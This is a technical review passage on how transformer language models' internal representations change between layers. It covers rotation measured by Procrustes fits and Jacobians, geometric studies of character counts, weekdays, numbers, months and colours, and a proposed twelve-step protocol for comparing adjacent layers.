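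*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites the near-linear steps between layers as a reason to fit a linear operator to each topic's transitions. The identity matrix would also fit these transitions well, so only the operator's improvement over the identity is evidence about the topic.

Adjacent layers may also score higher in deeper models because each layer changes the representation less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* fits linear maps from a shallow model's residual stream to a deeper model's and finds that layers at the same relative depth match best. The deeper model seems to spread similar computations over more layers and make finer adjustments in each. If so, scores for adjacent layers in a 64-layer model are not directly comparable with those in a 16-layer model.

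### Rotation and remainder

Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, used orthogonal Procrustes analysis to measure how much of the change between layers is rotation, which none of the results above establish. They studied six instruction-tuned models on code generation and translation, and split each transition into a rigid rotation and the part that no rotation can explain. They separately measured the relative displacement, or how far the activations move.

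The amount of rotation was nearly constant across depth, but the non-rigid part varied and was largest at the last transition. Displacement was typically larger in the early and late layers than in the middle third. Within each model, the displacement curves hardly changed between conditions, although the final displacement and the non-rigid part were larger when the model generated non-English text. Bhattacharya and Kolli present these as descriptive regularities and do not claim that they measure computational effort or reveal causes.

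A constant amount of rotation across layers could be an artifact of how it is measured. Oskin notes that two unrelated d × d orthogonal matrices differ by about √(2d) in Frobenius norm, which is 91 for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. When rotation is measured as the distance of the full fitted matrix from the identity, and the data leave many directions undetermined, those directions can add a large and nearly constant amount at every layer. Repeating the fit within the directions that the data determine would rule this out.

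Oskin made this comparison in his own model, which is 768 dimensions wide. He fitted each rotation to about 250,000 token vectors, enough to determine it fully, and then tested it on the directions that represent concepts, which he had not used in the fit. The rotation explained 93 percent of their variance in the next layer, while assuming no movement explained 76 percent. The average turn was about 29 degrees per layer. A rigid turn of that size would by itself reduce the no-movement figure to 75 percent, which agrees with the measured 76 percent. The distance of such a rotation from the identity matrix would be 13.9, well below the 39 expected for unrelated matrices of this width.

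Rotation accounts for 17 of the 24 percentage points of variance that the no-movement assumption leaves unexplained, so a measure that ignores rotation would miss most of the change here.

The full token vectors behave differently over longer spans. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation captured only 38 percent of the change, and the vectors grew to 1.74 times their original length. Oskin concludes that the model adds its prediction late rather than rotating earlier content towards the output directions. This could explain why the non-rigid part peaked at the last transition in Bhattacharya and Kolli's models. However, his evidence comes from a 125-million-parameter model, and only five of his nine training runs produced usable models.

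### Layer Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a tiny change in the layer's input affects its output. The residual connection makes it

J = I + R,

where I is the identity matrix and R is the derivative of the update. They computed Jacobians for 1,000 Wikipedia text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B.

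For each layer, Fernando and Guitchounts found the 64 input directions that the average Jacobian amplifies most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. Self-alignment is the overlap between these two sets. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which only stretches along perpendicular axes, and about 0.016 for unrelated sets of directions in 4,096 dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. They describe this as a progression from rotation-dominated early layers to nearly symmetric late ones.

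"Rotation" here means a turn combined with a very uneven stretch. The turn appears as low self-alignment, which means that the directions a layer amplifies most come out pointing elsewhere. A pure rotation would amplify all directions equally, but in Llama's early layers the strongest amplification was about a million times the weakest. The paper also reports the Henrici departure, which is 0 for any pure rotation and was 0.91 in the early layers.

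The paper also reports that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each corresponding to a rotation in a plane. This is weak evidence of learned rotation, because a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries would have about 99 percent complex eigenvalues.

The late symmetry comes largely from the residual connection. R, which leaves out the identity matrix, had a self-alignment below about 0.20 in every layer. The size of R relative to J fell from 0.963 to 0.518, so the identity had more influence in later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that the blocks' own computation never becomes symmetric, which is consistent with their numbers. "Near-symmetric" therefore describes the sum of the block and its residual connection, not the block alone.

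Training lowered OLMo's self-alignment from 0.64 to 0.43 in the early layers, from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers, and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late layers. The turns in the early and middle layers are therefore at least partly learned.

### Why the two findings can both be true

Bhattacharya and Kolli found nearly constant rotation across depth, while Fernando and Guitchounts found much more rotation in early layers than in late ones. These results do not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. High-variance directions largely determine a Procrustes rotation, whereas a Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes around each activation, including in directions where the activations hardly vary.

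For the months, the Jacobian and Procrustes alignment of the centroids can give different results. Suppose each month's prompts form a small cloud around its centroid, and a layer moves every cloud to the next month's position without rotating the cloud itself. Small differences within each cloud stay the same, so the Jacobian is the identity and the self-alignment is 1, but Procrustes alignment of the centroids finds a 30-degree rotation. If the layer instead rotates each cloud around a stationary centroid, the Jacobian is a rotation, but Procrustes alignment finds none.

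Oskin tested how large the difference is in a real model by comparing the average derivative of each update with the best linear fit to it. Stein's lemma implies that these two matrices are equal if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. On synthetic Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was 0.98. On real activations it was only 0.44, so the two approaches can give quite different linear maps even for the same layers of the same model.

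Fernando and Guitchounts passed each last-token vector through a layer as if it were the only token, so their Jacobians omit what attention brings in from other tokens. In a question about months, attention may bring the month to the last token. Activations recorded during an ordinary run include that information, so a Procrustes fit to them can detect the movement it causes.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the findings are consistent. The studies used different models and texts. A direct test would compute both measures on the same layers, with the same prompts and the same definition of rotation.

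### The case for aligning first

A plain cosine can't distinguish information that has disappeared from information that has moved to other directions with its arrangement intact. If a direction turned by 29 degrees in the same plane at every layer, its cosine with its original position would be 0.87 after one layer, 0.53 after two and 0.05 after three. A probe trained on the first layer would fail by the fourth, even though no information had been lost. Aligning the layers before comparing them removes this movement, so the comparison measures how much of the arrangement remains.

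Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, used alignment to follow a transformer's logical state, meaning what it represents about each statement as the computation proceeds. They trained an eight-layer model, 256 dimensions wide, on logic problems made of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C". In implicit deduction, the model must determine whether a conclusion follows without writing out the intermediate steps.

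Each token's input vector was the sum of the token's embedding and embeddings for its logical roles, such as "rule" or "conclusion", so the researchers knew which directions to look for. They used Procrustes alignment to rotate each layer's activations back into the input space, then computed the cosine between the rotated activations and the role embeddings. Without alignment, the similarity fell with depth, but alignment restored much of it and separated tokens that had a role from those that did not. They also rotated the layers into the output space to follow the model's state towards its answer.

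Vompa and Tammet interpret this as layers reorganising features nonlinearly while rotating the space that contains them. They cite the near-perfect "Procrustes similarity" that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported, but that score allowed any linear map, so it does not specifically support a rotation. Their own recovery of the role directions is better evidence of rotation. A stronger test would leave out one role when fitting each rotation, then check whether the rotation recovers that role's direction.

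The alignment also uses a rotation that the model does not apply, so recovering a role at layer 6 shows that the information is still there in a similar arrangement, but not that the weights of layer 7 can use it. The angle of the fitted rotation and the cosine before alignment would show how far the circle of months had moved from the directions that an earlier layer used.

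## Single factors followed through language models

Most published work on named factors, such as weekdays, numbers and colours, describes the factor's shape in one layer or in each layer separately. Direct comparisons of adjacent layers are rare, and the largest one covers concepts with only two levels. The single-layer studies are still useful because they explain how a shape arises and test whether the model uses it.

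### A character count built by many attention heads

The most detailed account is Gurnee and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width at which earlier lines ended, and the length of the next word. None of these numbers appears in its input, which consists of tokens. The researchers rewrapped prose passages so that each line ended at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20, …, 150. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

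The 150 centroids of the character count in layer 2 form the twisting curve described earlier, with 95 percent of their variance in six components. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single number takes up several dimensions. First, on a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need vectors of very different lengths. Second, a linear map can rotate a curve but can only shift and rescale a line.

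Using six dimensions instead of 150 has a side effect that the researchers call ringing. Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar only to the vectors for nearby counts. In six dimensions, the similarity between two vectors drops below zero when their counts are moderately far apart, then rises again as the counts get further apart.

Attention heads build the curve. A head is part of a layer that scores earlier tokens for relevance to the current one and adds a weighted average of their contents to the stream. Each important head in layer 0 attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. As the line grows, each head's output moves along a nearly straight path, but the outputs of different heads move at different points in the line.

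Adding straight paths can produce a bend. Suppose one head's output grows along one axis between counts 1 and 50, and a second head's output grows along a perpendicular axis between counts 51 and 100. Their sum turns 90 degrees at count 50. The heads in layer 1 refine the curve from layer 0. Predictions of the count from five layer 0 heads had an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.97 from eleven heads in the first two layers.

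Gurnee and colleagues analysed the count mostly in single layers. They also trained probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is the closest they came to comparing layers. With each layer, the similarity between probes for different counts became more sharply peaked and the ringing grew stronger.

This sharpening could come from a linear map that stretches some directions more than others. For example, a closed curve could combine three circles in perpendicular planes, with the counts going round them once, twice and three times. If the circles hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the variance in one layer and a third each in the next, the similarity peak narrows, but a linear map still converts the first layer's curve into the second's. Linear CKA between the layers would be 0.85, Procrustes similarity 0.95 and every canonical correlation 1. Fitting a linear map between the actual centroids of layers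 1 and 2 would show how much of the sharpening such a stretch explains.

### Rotation inside a head

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, on a similar curve. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the current count with this width. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the current token's vector x by one matrix, the earlier token's vector y by another, and taking the dot product:

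score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y).

In a boundary head, the two matrices rotate the curves relative to each other so that count i aligns with a width slightly larger than i. The score is therefore highest when only a few characters remain.

A simplified example shows why extra dimensions help. Suppose counts and widths both lie on a circle, with 2.4 degrees per character. Turning the counts by 12 degrees puts count 45 on width 50, so the score peaks with five characters remaining. With 15 remaining, the score is still 0.91 of the maximum, so the estimate is blurred. Now add two circles that the counts go round two and three times as fast, each contributing equally with the first. The score at 15 falls to 0.63 of the maximum. The ringing also reappears, with the score reaching −0.44 at 35 and returning to zero at 55.

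This rotation turns one factor relative to another within a single layer, and only in the small space where the head computes its scores. It does not move the curves in the residual stream, so comparing the count's centroids before and after the layer would not detect it. A rotation between layers, by contrast, moves the centroids in the stream itself and affects every later component that reads them.

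Boundary heads add a new quantity to the stream, an estimate of the characters remaining. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together produce a curve with evenly spaced points. Two components hold 92 percent of the curve's variance. At about 90 percent of the model's depth, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

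### Testing whether the model uses the curve

Gurnee and colleagues removed the main components of the count from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but hardly changed elsewhere. As a baseline, the researchers also removed random subspaces of the same size.

They also changed the model's representation of the count while keeping the text the same. At the end of a line with 42 characters, they subtracted the mean vector for that count and added the mean for another count c. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They made the substitution at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers at once, so the experiment does not show which layer's representation of the count the boundary heads use.

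A third test used the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

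### The count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of this study on 1,000 web documents wrapped to 150 characters. T-Tech trained a separate linear probe for the count on each layer of seven models, then applied principal component analysis to the centroids of the best layer.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in three components |
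|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The results differ from those for Claude 3.5 Haiku in two ways. The best layer was never among the first two, whereas a probe after layer 1 of Claude reached 0.985. Three components captured most of the variance in six of the models. The test texts may explain part of the difference, because Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths and T-Tech used only one.

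Size alone did not determine whether a model could do the task. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 percent of the line breaks correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410M predicted 63.8 percent. T-Tech suspects that differences in the training data explain the gap.

T-Tech also reports that the curve turns counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen but clockwise in Gemma-2 and GPT-2. This difference is meaningless because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one axis reverses the direction. In the three stronger models, one full turn took about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. Because the fit used only one line width, the turn length could reflect either that width or the range of counts in the data. Repeating the fit on lines of 100 characters would help distinguish the two.

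Todd and colleagues independently found the count in Llama-3.1-8B, where their best probe was also at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Three components explained 96.8 percent of the centroids' variance, and the centroids traced a helix in the space they span. Removing these components greatly increased the model's error in placing line breaks at every width tested, while removing three random directions had almost no effect.

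They then trained the model to bring this helix closer to an ideal one. The ideal helix explained 69 percent of the variance of individual tokens before training and 93 percent after it, and the mean error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task reduced the error further, to 4.6 characters, but the ideal helix then explained only 73 percent of the variance. Copying just the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9 characters. So the count's subspace is necessary for good predictions, but the more regular shape inside it did not produce most of the improvement.

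Neither group compared one layer with the next. Probes fitted separately to each layer have the same R² whether the curve stays in place or moves to another plane.

### Weekdays on a ring or on spokes

There are only seven weekdays, whereas a count can take 150 values, and it is unclear whether the points between weekdays mean anything. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues reported that weekdays and months form circles in calendar order. They also found that adding an early time of day moved a weekday's vector towards the previous day, and adding a late time moved it towards the next. The circle might therefore represent time continuously.

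In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times. The first principal component mostly reflected the time, and the next two contained the circle of weekdays. Almost all (99.8 percent) of the variation between the mean vectors for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. Clock times moved the vectors around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vectors about as far as clock times did.

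Moving the weekday's vector halfway to the next day also had almost no effect on the model's predictions about time. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", it changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A movement of the same length outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours.

Sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," the vectors stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain. The centroid of those vectors could still fall between the two days, where few individual prompts lay.

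Gupta and colleagues then took 49,678 excerpts from web text, each ending in a weekday. The vectors for a given weekday had a typical scatter of 0.65 circle radii, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. For each excerpt, they replaced the day with each of the other six and subtracted the mean of the seven vectors. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and revealed seven distinct clusters. Context mostly shifts the whole circle without rotating it, so averaging over contexts does not blur the circle.

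### Steering along the curve

In 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether moving through the measured geometry changes what the model does. They used manifold steering, which moves an activation along a smooth curve fitted through the centroids. Steering Llama around the weekday curve at layer 28, close to the output, changed its predicted probabilities smoothly from one day to the next.

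Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but applied it at layer 2. For a prompt with activation a and weekday s, the steered activation is

x = a + σ(u) − c(s),

where c(s) is the weekday's centroid and σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve. They increased u in equal steps and recorded the output and the activations in later layers. The response was close to a staircase. It changed little near each weekday and quickly between them, and the contrast became stronger from layer to layer.

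They also computed the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 at many points on and around the circle. The later layer was least sensitive near the seven weekdays, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like spokes. The pattern comes partly from the seven weekday words in the vocabulary, since it became weaker but did not disappear when the researchers excluded those words from the output.

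The two steering results are compatible. Near the output, a small movement changes the predicted probabilities almost directly, while a movement at layer 2 passes through many nonlinear layers that can suppress or amplify it. Smooth behavior after late steering is therefore weak evidence that the model uses intermediate positions.

This study followed an artificial change through successive layers but did not compare the weekday circle in one layer with the circle in the next. Such a comparison would miss something the study reveals. If the seven centroids form the same circle in layers 2 and 28, CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 1, even if the layers between them map the arcs in steps, because centroids contain no information about points between levels. This may not matter for weekdays, since natural text seldom puts activations between the levels. For a continuous factor, the researcher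 would need levels close enough together to detect such steps.

### Numbers and months in base 10

Number representations change during computation and move between tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies sums a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It models the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls the resulting shape a generalized helix. The period of 10 captures the last digit, and the period of 2 captures whether the number is even.

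They fitted this helix separately at each layer and tested it by patching. They ran the model on a different sum, replaced the activation at the first number with the fitted value for a, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to a + b. At the best layer, the full original activation raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and polynomials with as many terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not raise it.

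Principal components did better than the helix on three of five tasks other than addition, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5. The helix therefore describes well what the model uses for addition, but not everything the model represents about a number.

In GPT-J, patching the helix worked much better after the first layer than before it, so that layer strongly affects the fit. Attention heads in layers 9 to 14 then copy the helices of a and b to the last token. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested these roles by patching and did not measure how the shape changed between adjacent layers.

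This sequence creates a problem for centroids. Suppose the last token contains a perfect helix for a + b, and the researcher averages over all b from 0 to 99 to get a centroid for each a. For every a, the sum a + b takes each position on each circle equally often, so all four circles average to zero and only the straight part of the helix remains. The layer would appear to have flattened the first number's helix, although it represents the sum perfectly.

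The same happens in the month questions. With offsets 1 to 84, every input month leads to each answer month seven times, so a circle of answer months at the last token averages out in the input-month centroids. Grouping the same prompts by answer would reveal it.

The calendar circle that researchers often plot for months may not be the shape that Llama-3.1-8B computes with. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds months using the same base-10 features it uses for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Todd and colleagues built on this finding with tests at layer 18, where fine-tuning on month questions increased the R² of the base-10 circles by 0.23 on average and that of circles with other periods by about 0.04.

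Suppose one layer represents the twelve months only as a circle with period 12, and the next represents them only as a circle with period 10. In the second layer, January (month 1) would coincide with November (month 11), and February with December. Linear CKA between the two layers would still be 0.90 and Procrustes similarity 0.95, so neither score would reveal that these pairs had merged.

### Colours compared with human perception

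A model's representation of colour can also be compared with human perception, because researchers have measured how similar colours look to people. CIE-LAB gives each colour three coordinates, and the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gave models written colour descriptions, averaged each description's token vectors, and computed RBF CKA between every layer and CIE-LAB.

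For human-written descriptions, the score peaked in the early or middle layers and fell by about 80 percent towards the output. The researchers repeated the measurement on samples of 122 English descriptions, the size of their smallest dataset, to compare datasets fairly. In these samples, five text-only models had peaks between 0.20 and 0.26 and final scores between 0.08 and 0.17. Three of the models peaked at layer 0, before any transformer layer had processed the words. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had peaks of 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", stayed at or below 0.10.

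Loyola and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on each layer. For warm against cool colours, the best classifier reached 96.7 percent accuracy, at layer 6 of Mistral-7B. Alignment was only weakly linked to accuracy, though they interpret the link as evidence that the geometry matters for such tasks. Of 120 correlations between measures of geometry and accuracy, 15 were statistically significant, when about 6 would be expected by chance at the 5 percent level. In the size-matched test, Mistral's alignment peaked at layer 0, not at layer 6.

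Comparing each layer with a fixed reference reveals little about how similar the layers are to each other. Since the arccosine of CKA is a distance, the triangle inequality sets a minimum angle between two layers. Gemma-2-2B's average score fell from 0.257 at the peak to 0.091 at the end, which corresponds to angles of 75.1 and 84.8 degrees. The two layers must therefore differ by at least 9.7 degrees, so CKA between them could be anywhere from close to 0 to 0.99. Loyola and colleagues could have computed it from the same activations.

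### How far concept directions turn

The most extensive comparison of successive layers uses factors with two levels. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts, such as negation, urgency and sarcasm, in 29 models. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. At every layer, Henry averaged each group's last-token activations and took the direction from one mean to the other.

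When a factor has only two levels, the scores that ignore rotation can't detect a change between layers. After centring, the two centroids are always opposite points at equal distances from the origin, so linear CKA, Procrustes similarity and the canonical correlation are 1 for any two layers in which the centroids differ. Only a comparison in the shared coordinates can detect a change, such as the cosine between the directions from one centroid to the other in each layer.

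Henry divided each model's layers into segments, each around a depth where the two groups were especially well separated, and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each segment. The cosine averaged 0.285 over 493 concept-model pairs and was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of them. Henry ignored the cosine's sign, so a complete reversal would count as no change.

This number depends on segment length, because longer segments allow more turning. The correlation between a segment's cosine and its number of layers was −0.53. The change from one layer to the next is easier to interpret. One minus the cosine averaged 0.295, which corresponds to a turn of roughly 45 degrees per layer.

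Sampling error also lowers the cosine. Henry estimated this effect by computing each direction twice, from separate halves of the sentence pairs. In seven models the two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970, but he measured this only where separation was greatest. The direction at the start of a segment is probably noisier, particularly in the first layer, where the last token has received little information from the rest of the sentence. Noise alone could explain a cosine of 0.285 only if two half-sample estimates at the start had a cosine of about 0.04, assuming independent errors in the two layers. Noise that strong is unlikely for most pairs, but measuring it at both ends would settle the question.

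Removing the concept's direction just after a segment reduced the final separation between the groups by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions. Directions taken after the segments worked better than those from the separation peaks in 69.2 percent of pairs. Henry first attributed this to waiting until the direction had settled. But most of the advantage disappeared in a control that used other layers at similar depth, where the settled layers did better in only 53.3 percent of pairs. There is good evidence that the direction turns, but little evidence that the point where the turning slows down has a special role.

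### A protocol for two adjacent layers

These results and the tests of the similarity measures suggest the following procedure, illustrated for the input month in layers 10 and 11.

1. Choose the token position before choosing the measure. In GPT-J, a number's helix is present at its own token from the first layers but reaches the last token only in layers 9 to 14. The same two layers can therefore show no change at one token and a new shape at another.

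2. Combine every month with every context equally often. The 1,008 questions with offsets 1 to 84 do this. Unbalanced contexts can make unrelated month layouts look alike.

3. Record both layers in the same run and compute the twelve centroids in each. Keep the individual activations too, after subtracting each context's mean over the twelve months. This subtraction reduced the scatter of weekdays from 0.65 to 0.23 radii and would reveal a circle that turns with the context.

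4. Group the prompts by every other variable that the model might compute, such as the answer month. If the input month's circle disappears while an answer circle appears, the layer has probably begun to replace one factor with the other.

5. Estimate the sampling error in both layers by comparing centroids from two halves of the prompts. Henry's estimate from a single depth leaves the noise at the start of his segments unknown.

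6. List the variance of each component, then repeat the main scores with each month left out, because one displaced month can dominate them.

7. Compare the centroids without aligning them first. Report the cosine between the two centred matrices, the size of the layer's update relative to its input, and the principal angles between the main components. Adjacent layers share coordinates, and in Oskin's model a rotation accounted for most of the change in concept directions.

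8. Fit the ladder of maps, from a shift to a general linear map, on one half of the prompts. Test each map on the other half and on months left out of the fit. Without held-out data, twelve centroids in thousands of dimensions can make almost any fit look good.

9. Compute debiased CKA and compare it with three baselines: shuffled months, the score expected from adding an uncorrelated update, and an untrained copy of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncorrelated updates alone would produce scores nearly as high as the measured ones.

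10. Check for merged months directly. Estimate the distance between every pair of centroids from independent halves of the prompts, and compare each month's nearest neighbours in the two layers. The change from a calendar circle to a base-10 circle merges two pairs of months but leaves CKA at 0.90.

11. Test whether the model uses the shape. In each layer separately, replace the June centroid with the September centroid within the month subspace, and check whether the answer moves by three months. Do the same in a random subspace of equal size. Gurnee and colleagues' substitution of character counts is the model for this test, but changing one layer at a time makes it possible to compare the two layers.

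12. Test the fitted rotation in the same way. Take the difference between June and September in layer 10, apply the rotation, and add the result to June's activations in layer 11. If the answer changes as much as it does with layer 11's own difference, the rotation preserves what later layers use. As the experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues showed, a small squared error does not guarantee this.
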